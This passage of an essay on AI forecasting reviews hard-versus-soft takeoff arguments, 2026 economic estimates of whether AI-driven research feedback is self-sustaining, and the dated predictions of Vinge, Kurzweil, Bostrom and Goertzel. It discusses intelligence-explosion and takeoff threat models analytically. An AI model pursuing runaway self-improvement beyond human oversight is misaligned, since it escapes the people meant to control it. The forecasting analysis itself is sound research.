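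About fifteen years after Yudkowsky described his three schools, a LessWrong contributor judged that Accelerating Change and Event Horizon had come out best and that Intelligence Explosion had been "interestingly wrong". Sudden jumps did occur as AI systems grew, but each one only made some new task possible and did not set off a chain of others.

The main argument against a hard takeoff was physical. An ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, each time it erases a bit of information. AIs that follow the known scaling laws need much more computation to become a little smarter, so they would have to gather energy and build hardware, and a takeover would take years. The writer thought a hard takeoff would need quantum computers or others that avoid the limit.

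One commenter answered that physical limits don't settle the question, because a computer might improve by twenty orders of magnitude and still fall short of some of them. The writer replied that this bound applied to quantum computers and that ordinary ones face a far tighter limit. Another commenter pointed out that the scaling laws describe one way of training AI, and an AI might invent a better one. A third objected to the whole exercise, since no Singularity had happened and nobody could yet say which school had described it correctly. When pressed, the writer said that the world was only on the early part of an exponential curve.

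The last objection seems to rule out the word "wrong", because machines could not yet do the research on their own. The energy argument is weaker than its author thought, because it assumes that software won't improve much. It does support a narrower point that Yudkowsky had made with his reactor analogy, that a takeoff lasting days has to come mostly from better software on existing computers.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

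By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work of AI research for people to start estimating the strength of the feedback. In September the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked a more exact version of Yudkowsky's question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI algorithms become twice as efficient, so that the same results need half the computation, does the pace at which researchers find further improvements more than double?

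If the pace exactly doubles, progress stays exponential. If it less than doubles, the percentage rate of progress gradually falls toward zero. If it more than doubles, progress keeps speeding up even with no more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme case in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does in Yudkowsky's old series of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ years. Their threshold is stricter than the reactor's because exponential growth is only the borderline case, whereas in the reactor any *k* above 1 produces it.

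Two effects compete. Discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, and in fields from farming to semiconductors this has been strong enough to prevent any self-sustaining acceleration. Against that, better algorithms make better AIs, which help with the research. To find out whether the help is large enough, the economists multiply three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI ability × gain in ability from better algorithms

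The process accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. They set the first at 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at about the same rate. They put the third at 6.5, measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The second must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

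They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time nobody had clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all, and one well-known trial had found that it slowed them down. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required a speed-up of more than nine times.

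This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to 2026, but the conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also collected a newer estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below 9. They did not make this calculation themselves, and it is not enough to conclude that the acceleration has begun. Research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would raise the threshold again, and they think the fourfold speed-up is "very likely" too high. But they also believe that the gain per point is rising.

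The companies' own figures mostly measure something easier than research progress. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported how much more code its engineers were merging. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart of what OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents. He suspected that spending had jumped in late July when staff got access to a new model.

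| Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer up about 8 times from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Volume of code |
| Speed-up of about 4 times, according to Anthropic staff | Opinion |
| Speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, according to a wider survey of technical workers | Opinion |
| Anthropic's model beat human researchers' choices 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for its 2025 models | Judgement in research decisions |
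| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for coding by AI up 100 times in six months | Use |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents up from almost nothing to about $600 between February and late August 2026 | Use |

An engineer who merges eight times as much code does not make AI progress eight times faster, partly because progress also depends on computing power. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on final training runs. If researchers have to wait for chips to test new ideas, faster coding mostly makes the wait longer. This is Hanson's objection in a new form, with scarce computing power in place of a large community of tool builders.

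These tools spread gradually, which fits Christiano's prediction better than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company whose staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents edit whole files. A somewhat worse AI researcher came before a good one, and companies used it. This history is also evidence against the most alarming assumption in Yudkowsky's 2001 table, that a program without general intelligence could set off an open-ended rise. Programs far more capable than Eurisko now help improve their successors, and no hard takeoff has followed. However, he had offered that assumption as a safety margin, never as a forecast.

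Improvement could also accelerate for a while and then stall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but may not get beyond the low-hanging fruit. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each taking half the computation, and AI eliminates almost all the computation in one of them. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, but it won't improve further until AI gets better at the other step.

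Computing power may set another limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In their extreme illustration, ability equals the computing power *T* multiplied by whichever is smaller, *T* or the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 100, raising the quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing. A hard takeoff would then be impossible, because an AI could not improve much without new chips. They warn that the pattern may be an accident of history, since companies that kept buying more chips had little reason to look for algorithms that worked without them.

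Two of the paper's authors discussed these obstacles in an earlier research note (2026) for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any obstacle and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 also thought a sharp acceleration possible but unlikely. The typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The typical superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8 per cent.

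All these measurements come from a process in which people still do part of the work. They are evidence of whether AI research is speeding up, and a fair test of the idea that even crude self-improving programs would improve at a runaway pace, but they can't show how long a takeoff would last once machines did all the research. A loop above the economists' threshold could still take years if each round had to wait for experiments and new chips, while one that ran on software alone might take weeks. The first few rounds also wouldn't show which side of the threshold a loop was on, because loops just above and just below it look much the same at the start.

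## Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil on their own dates

Vinge, like Yudkowsky, still expected a hard takeoff, but unlike Yudkowsky he also kept his dates. He gave a range of years in 1993 and was still defending it in 2010, though he spent a good part of his talks on how it might turn out wrong. Kurzweil has kept his dates even longer and has graded his own earlier predictions.

### Vinge's window

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the body of the essay, which is also online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he went further and wrote that they would actually create it in that time. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had already been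 saying this for thirty years. To avoid a date that kept moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030".

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is 37 years after the essay, seven more than the thirty he is usually quoted on. He didn't give a probability for an arrival outside that range.

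Vinge also defined the event broadly. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become superhuman through very close links with computers or through biology. He thought improving human minds was probably easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At an August 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also expected many false starts with the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only when computers were substantially more powerful than brains. If computers matched the brain only at the late end of that range, AI would arrive after his window,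 and his forecast would depend on one of the other routes getting there first.

Two minorities at the workshop disagreed with Moravec. One thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while the other thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the first gap would close in about 2007 and the second in about 2042. Vinge accepted that the second group might be right. In that case, he wrote, the Singularity might never happen, because hardware would stop improving once its design became too hard for people to automate.

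### Whether he moved it

Vinge kept the same window in every statement he made about it between 1993 and 2010. The essay's reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, includes a note he added in 2003, in which he still found the range reasonable. In June 2008 he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the Singularity that he stood by 2030, barring a catastrophe. Two years later he told an AI conference that his friends had begun to ask, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He answered, in the notes published as Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, that he still expected the same schedule.

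Vinge died in March 2024, aged 79, six years before the latest date he had forecast. Some critics suspected forecasters of choosing dates they could hope to live to see.

In 1993 Vinge discussed catastrophe mainly as something the Singularity might cause. By 2005 he was making an exception for it, calling the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. This is a weaker claim than it sounds. If someone gives a 50 per cent chance to a global disaster, 30 per cent to a Singularity and 20 per cent to stagnation, the Singularity is the most likely non-catastrophic outcome but will probably not happen. The exception is still fair, because a catastrophe would be hard to invent after the fact, and everybody would know if, for example, a world war had destroyed the chip industry in 2028.

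Vinge kept his dates for much the same reasons he had chosen them. In 2010 he noted that computers had reached petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations a second, and that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's curve. He also pointed to the spread of computer models and statistical methods through the sciences. Yet he knew that a hardware curve could prove little. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge 2005), he advised programmers not to believe any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", or any "single grand projection", but to work out several futures and watch for signs of each. He offered four: a collapse of all computing, a permanent plateau, the Singularity, and a world of total surveillance.

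This advice counts against a window that he derived mostly from one trend. He could reply that a 25-year range is looser than most projections, and that he was only saying what would surprise him. But he never explained why the range should end in 2030 rather than 2040 or 2050.

### Hours, years or decades

He was less consistent about the speed of the change than about its date.

| When | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
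|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps over a century |
| April 2005 | A few days or hours | Years |
| September 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours | Years, perhaps with no agreed start or end |
| 2008 | A matter of hours | (no length given) |

A soft takeoff would make Vinge's forecast window harder to judge. People could name the year of a change that took a few days, but one that took thirty years could begin before 2030 and end long after, so his defenders and critics could both claim to have been right.

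Vinge thought a hard takeoff was likely but hoped he was wrong. In a 2005 talk, he compared it to an avalanche or an earthquake because it might give no useful warning (Vinge, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, September 2005). He credited Kurzweil and Moravec with soft takeoff scenarios, which he found much easier to be hopeful about. In a 2008 interview, he thought people could do a good deal to shape the change if it took years (Orban, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*).

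Vinge's case for a transition within hours was thin. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the 2008 passage in which he imagines researchers trying variations on a theory until one experiment works and transforms the world. He supported this with Slammer, a worm that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003, and with the rise of early humans, who changed things far faster than other animals could. Slammer is evidence that a program can copy itself very quickly onto existing computers, but its copies were no cleverer than the original. The comparison with humans is a reason to expect a large increase in speed, but early humans took many thousands of years to dominate the planet, so it doesn't show whether the next change would take hours or decades.

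### Signs of success and failure

Unlike the other forecasters, Vinge kept describing a future in which he was wrong. In 1998, replying to commentators whose essays Hanson had collected, he asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that nothing had happened, and that they had to explain why this had been obvious all along.

Vinge's own explanation was software, and he gave the same reason a little later for ranking no Singularity second, in the list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). His mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", holds that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If hardware improves from 1,000 units to a million and then to a billion, the software's usefulness rises by only three points each time, from 3 to 6 to 9.

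He did not claim that the law was true. He used it to work out what people ought to see if it were:

- Large software projects would keep failing, however much money people spent on them. He considered this a weak sign, since some would fail in any case.
- Programmers would go on writing software as engineers, specifying each step. If they turned instead to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably coming. In that case, he thought, the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms within ten or fifteen years.
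- Research groups on the way to a Singularity would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and people who lost work to machines would stop finding it elsewhere.

The second sign was his best forecast. His window of ten to fifteen years from 1998 ran from 2008 to 2013, and in 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, beat its rivals by a wide margin in a leading image-recognition contest. Developers now train their most capable AI systems on examples instead of writing out the rules. Vinge had described this approach in his April 2005 talk, where he listed neural networks among the biological methods that hardware might at last be ready for and imagined programming as a kind of teaching.

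The mock law wasn't entirely wrong either. Developers of these systems have to multiply their computing power for each further step in ability, which is roughly the pattern he feared. They have kept going because they were able to add that much computing power.

In 1993 Vinge also expected that, if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, mainly because the chips ran too hot, and an observer in 2006 could easily have taken this for the leveling off he described. But manufacturers went on improving performance by putting more processors to work at once.

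Vinge's most detailed account of how the Singularity might fail to happen is his talk for the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that starts when nobody can write software that makes good use of faster machines. Customers lose interest in buying them, manufacturers slow down, and basic research on materials stagnates for lack of better computers. People have wonderful entertainment and huge databases that they can't properly exploit. He imagined that by 2040 elderly nerds would be wandering around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

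Events up to 2026 contradict the second step of this chain, since AI companies are buying all the advanced chips they can get. The evidence on work is less clear, because machines have taken over many tasks but lasting mass unemployment of the kind he meant has not appeared.

The method is weak because none of the signs is connected to 2030. They help distinguish a world in which the Singularity eventually comes from one in which it never does. Neural networks could have succeeded in 2012 even if the Singularity were still fifty years away. Vinge's signs have done well, but they do little to support his dates.

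Yudkowsky had argued in 1998 that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wrote that he felt a strong emotional pull towards this view, and that the feeling ought to make him more careful, because many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, a date he traces to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and the Singularity to arrive in 2045, a date he gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

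Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps people build the next. He plots how much computing a thousand dollars will buy and extends the curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to imitate a human brain, and expected PC-sized computers to reach that speed by the end of the 2010s. He expected researchers to have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely from scanning and copying the brain. He allowed a few more years to combine the hardware and software, and so predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

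Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from the same curve. He calculated that by then a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so if the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would buy 10³⁵. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, total 10²⁶. The machines built in a single year would therefore have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and he placed the Singularity at this point.

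Kurzweil's 2045 date depends partly on the threshold he chose. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in about 25 years means doubling every nine months, and at that pace a factor of 1,000 takes about seven and a half years. If he had chosen machines a million times as powerful as humanity instead of a billion, the same curve would have given him about 2037. His 2029 date is more vulnerable to error, because it depends on software that nobody had written when he named it.

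Kurzweil's dates are also easier to keep than Yudkowsky's were, since Yudkowsky's depended on his own plans, which changed. Kurzweil derives his from a smooth curve, so a disappointing year or a failed project gives him little reason to move them.

### The score of 86 per cent

Kurzweil defends the method by pointing to his record. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about the year 2009.

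| His grade | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

Kurzweil's score of 86 per cent combines the first two rows. He called predictions "essentially correct" if they came true a year or two late.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the existing assessments and recruited volunteers to make another. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's 1999 text into 172 statements, which the volunteers marked as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They judged about as many wrong as right.

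Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of this gap, since his score would still be 78 per cent without it. Most of the difference must come from how strictly a grader reads each sentence, and perhaps from how the text was divided. For example, he had predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. A generous grader could point to the good dictation software on sale that year, while a strict one could point out that nearly everybody still typed. Authors tend to remember the trend they had in mind when they made a prediction, which outsiders have to judge by its wording alone.

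Half right is still respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead. But in 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, and 34 volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. The twenty-year result is the more relevant of the two, since 2029 was thirty years away when Kurzweil first named it. It is not decisive, because many of the failures concerned the everyday use of particular gadgets, and someone can be wrong about those and right about the general course of AI.

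### The dates in late 2026

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. Nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by then, so the prediction in the body of his essay failed. The abstract is harder to judge, because in it Vinge predicted only that the means to create one would exist. If somebody builds such a machine in 2028 with methods and chips much like those of 2023, a defender could argue that the abstract was right. Vinge's outer date of 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2029 have not yet passed.

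Kurzweil has given his date an unusually clear test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must, among other conditions, convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took one language model for the human 73 per cent of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes, a much easier test than two hours with a determined judge.

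Other forecasts of general AI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. In the 2008 report that carried Vinge's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks set the standard as a machine with the eyesight of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the hands of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He strongly suspected that it would not come before 2030. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which two similar questions produced very different dates.

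| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | A computer passes a long Turing test |
| Vinge | By 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route |
| Brooks | After 2030 | A machine with all four childhood abilities |
| Grace and colleagues | 2047 (even odds) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Grace and colleagues | 2116 (even odds) | Machines can fully automate every occupation |

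The last two rows describe nearly the same outcome, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet their dates are 69 years apart. The estimates also change quickly. A year earlier, researchers gave 2060 for the first of the two questions. Vinge and Kurzweil both gave much earlier dates than the typical researcher did in 2023, though the survey's estimate also included a 10 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2027.

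Vinge's forecast is the easiest in the table to satisfy, but it may be the hardest to settle. He admitted in 2008 that if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, people could argue about whether the Singularity had happened. In 1993 he already thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Someone who counts a scientist working with the AI of 2026 as a superhuman intelligence could say that his forecast has already come true, but it has not if the standard is a machine that far surpasses every human.

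## Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel: forecasts updated in public

Vinge repeated his dates in talks and left his 1993 essay unchanged apart from one added note. In 1997, Bostrom wrote a paper on the arrival of superhuman AI, and he revisited its forecast in four dated postscripts over the next eleven years. Goertzel kept no such record. He made new forecasts as his projects changed, nearly always on the condition that the work was funded.

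### The case for the first third of the century

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This definition is narrower than Vinge's and excludes the scientific community, for example, because nobody can hold a conversation with it. Bostrom thanked Finney, Hanson and Sandberg for their suggestions, so the paper came out of much the same circle as the forecasts on the lists.

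He began by estimating how much computing a brain does, multiplying four rough figures:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise. For the low end he took Moravec's latest estimate from the retina, 10¹⁴, which is a thousand times smaller than his high estimate. That much computing power would be enough only if programmers learned to imitate a thousand neurons at a time with one efficient routine. Yudkowsky cut the requirement by at least as much in 2001 and moved his date earlier, whereas Bostrom used the lower figure as one end of a range.

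The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom projected growth from there at two rates, because chips had usually doubled in power every 18 months but had recently doubled every 12.

| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers got access to machines this powerful. Ten years after 2024 is 2034, about the end of the first third of the century, although he doesn't spell out that sum. He also doubted that the hardware trend had much predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, which meant after 2012, and the bottom row of the table depends on the trend continuing past that date.

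Bostrom had much less evidence for his software forecast. He expected researchers to copy the brain's basic principles, which required finding a few learning rules and the layout that the cortex starts with at birth. This could take a very long time if genes wired up every mental ability separately, so he collected evidence that the cortex is flexible. For example, when experimenters rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to sights. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012.

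The neural network that won that year's image-recognition contest doesn't make the guess right. Its builders trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error. Bostrom had set this method aside on the grounds that it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. The builders succeeded by scaling it up, without working out how the cortex learns.

Bostrom expected AIs to help build better AIs, but the last step of his argument did not depend on this causing an intelligence explosion. Once a machine matched a person, ordinary hardware progress would double its speed every 18 months, and programmers could copy one machine's expertise straight into another. After four and a half years, the machine would think eight times as fast as a person.

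### Four postscripts

| Date | What Bostrom reported | What happened to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1998 | IBM was to deliver a computer performing 10¹³ operations a second in 2000; a company had learned to stack chips | Unchanged; hardware on trend or slightly ahead |
| 28 August 2000 | IBM was planning Blue Gene, a machine performing over 10¹⁵, for about 2005 | Unchanged; hardware "somewhat faster than expected" |
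| 30 October 2005 | Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴; no dramatic breakthrough in general AI | Unchanged |
| 12 March 2008 | More interest in general AI, still no major breakthrough | Under 50 per cent by 2033 |

The first three postscripts are mostly about hardware, which was developing roughly as Bostrom had forecast. By 2005 Blue Gene/L had passed his lower estimate of the brain's processing power, within the window he had given. The record speed had doubled about every 12 or 13 months since 1997, close to the faster rate he had considered. But Blue Gene/L was only about a quarter as fast as the machine he had looked forward to in 2000, and he did not mention the shortfall.

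One figure in the 2005 postscript could have changed Bostrom's hardware dates. IBM and a Swiss institute had just started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times his own upper estimate. Supercomputers would have reached that speed in about 2022 or 2030 at his two rates of doubling. He reasonably treated the figure as an upper limit, since a simulation for biologists includes detail that a thinking machine may not need. He remarked that much of the paper could now be rewritten, but he did not revise it.

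In 2008 Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he thought superintelligence by 2033 less likely than not. He explained that he had deliberately written "the case for" it, and had never denied that someone could make a case against.

It is unclear whether Bostrom was changing his mind or only explaining himself. The original wording suggests he was only explaining himself, since he had promised only to present a case. In the body he called the hardware forecast "likely" but the software forecast only "not implausible". On the other hand, he included a section on why the past failures of AI don't count against its future and none on what does. He also didn't say in 2008 what probability he had given in 1997. A figure of 60 per cent would mean he had revised his forecast, while 40 per cent would mean he hadn't.

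Many people missed the correction or ignored it. An anonymous online tracker of AI predictions, Boys Who Cried AI, lists the paper as a forecast of 2033 with the status "open". The compiler quotes Bostrom as writing "the next [i.e. this] century". The brackets appear in the 2008 postscript but not in the abstract, so the compiler probably copied the sentence from the paragraph in which Bostrom explains that he doesn't expect superintelligence by 2033.

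By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom no longer derived a date from computing power. He reported surveys in which AI researchers collectively gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, assuming no serious disruption to science. He thought they gave too little probability to late dates. He himself saw a "fairly sizeable" chance by mid-century and some chance of a much earlier or much later arrival. He also observed that the expected date had been receding by a year every year, the exact reverse of the trend that had led Yudkowsky to 2008.

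A mid-century date is consistent with a probability below one half for 2033, so the book and the last postscript agree. But Bostrom had replaced a loose numerical estimate with a verbal one. He had little need of a date, since he argued in the book that superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came. In an article published soon afterwards, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) called the timing difficult to predict and complained that some reviewers had misunderstood his view of it.

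### Webmind, nearly finished

Goertzel was trying to build the kind of AI he forecast. In the late 1990s, he and some friends started Webmind to create a thinking machine and sell it. The company closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, Goertzel (2001) wrote *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a long and funny account of what had gone wrong.

The founders started with a few months' money and planned to fund the work by using pieces of the unfinished AI to predict the stock market. In 1999 the parts of the program that handled reasoning, language and learning began to work together, and Goertzel thought real intelligence was very near. Then the code became too tangled to extend, and his Brazilian programmers rewrote the core. By the end of 2000 the team again believed it had almost succeeded. When all the parts finally ran together in early 2001, the program had hundreds of interacting settings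 that nobody knew how to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it.

Goertzel blamed much of this on himself. He came from academic theory, had never managed a large software project, and had underestimated the engineering. The company sold its products badly. It was also unlucky, as an overseas investor withdrew at the last minute after eight months of negotiation. He didn't think the research could have gone much faster, since nobody doing something new knows in advance which paths are dead ends. He still thought the machine was three quarters complete, and compared his engineers to a team that has built a rocket and only has to fit the nosecone.

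In the same month, Goertzel (2001) forecast in *The Webmind AI Engine* that with funding the remaining team could complete a first version in 18 to 24 months. This program would know what it was and hold intelligent conversations. Within another couple of years it would be able to rewrite its own source code, which might well set off the Singularity.

His own account gives the best reason to doubt this schedule. He had just spent three and a half years with a team that peaked at 50 scientists and engineers, and had twice been wrong in thinking he was nearly done. "Three quarters" was also the share of the design his team had built, and nobody could know whether a complete version would think.

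### Ten years, if somebody pays

Goertzel and several of the Brazilians went on to build a successor called Novamente, at first in their spare time. Almost all the later forecasts concern this system or its lack of funding.

| When he made it | Forecast | Condition | Year due |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Webmind able to rewrite itself | Funding | About 2005 |
| June 2006, as a blog reported it | Equivalent of a young child | "Proper funding" | 2009 |
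| June 2006, as a blog reported it | Human-level AI | "Proper funding" | 2012 |
| 2006 | A positive Singularity | "If we really, really try" | 2016 |
| Early 2007 | Human-level AI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything going right | 2012 |
| Early 2007 | Powerful general AI from computer science | Concerted funding | 2020 |
| 2024 | Human-level AI "plausible" | None | 2027 to 2032 |

The blog post *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (2006) took its dates from Novamente's project plan, which also gave 2014 as the latest date. The two 2007 forecasts come from a talk in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI* (Goertzel, 2007), where Goertzel also guessed that people would need until about 2040 if they had to copy the brain. When he introduced the 2020 date, he admitted that it would seem arbitrary and that it had "a nice ring to it". He told the audience that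 predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that even Microsoft couldn't say when it would finish the next version of Windows.

In 2001 Goertzel had attributed the delays to his own mistakes as well as bad luck, but by 2004 he was blaming causes outside the project. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message to the SL4 list, Goertzel (2004) complained that programming languages and operating systems wasted his developers' time and that almost nobody would fund so radical a project. He thought that once somebody had built general AI, people would look back on this lack of support with incredulity.

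Goertzel also forwarded a colleague's appeal for $80,000 to reach a milestone by the end of 2005, a Novamente system that could talk and act in a simulated world. In early 2007 he said work in the simulated world was just getting started. The system was learning to play fetch, and the team had not done much on language, so the milestone was at least a year late. This small forecast is more useful than the grand ones because it had a near date and a result anyone could check.

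Most of the others have the form "if people do X, then Y will happen within ten years". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives general AI a 60 per cent chance within ten years if somebody funds it properly, 5 per cent if nobody does, and thinks the chance of proper funding is one in ten. Her overall forecast is then

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%.

Listeners who remember only "ten years" will think she expects general AI by then, though by her own figures it probably won't happen. If ten years pass without funding or general AI, her 60 per cent estimate will still be untested. Her claim could be true. Engineers often make claims like this, and clients can reasonably ask how long a bridge would take if they paid for it.

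Engineers, by contrast, can point to other bridges and state a price. Observers would have no clear way to agree on when people had begun to "really, really try." The condition that "everything went right" is worse, because any failure would show that something had gone wrong. Goertzel has conceded that he had not based his time estimate on a rigorous calculation, though he thought a fair test of his design would cost far less than the Manhattan Project.

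Goertzel did not consistently apply his condition that people really try. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he recalled his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and told the audience he had only seven years left. If the ten years start when people begin to try, and people had not begun, he still had all ten. He was probably joking, but counting down turned a conditional estimate into a plain date of 2016. His 2014 book of essays, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, restored the condition and kept the estimate at ten years, eight years after the talk.

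Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) reported Goertzel's claim that a project on that scale could produce general AI in under a decade, and observed that the head of an AI company probably had an interest in saying so. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), a survey he helped to run, gave the claim little support. Most of the experts surveyed expected human-level AI within the coming decades but doubted that massive funding would do much, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

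AI companies have since spent far more than the Manhattan Project cost, mainly on large neural networks rather than designs like Novamente. This gives Goertzel an excuse for his forecasts about his own system. The excuse is weaker for the 2020 forecast, which was about computer science methods in general, though he could still answer that the money came too late.

Goertzel's 2024 forecast dropped the condition about funding, since AI was already well funded by then. He told a conference that human-level AI was plausible within three to eight years, a period that has not yet ended, but added that nobody really knew.

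### What Goertzel concluded about safety

Goertzel drew a different lesson from these years than Yudkowsky, who had decided by 2003 that he must not start building. In an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel attacked the belief that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity. He recalled that OpenCog was the only thing he had directed as the institute's director of research.

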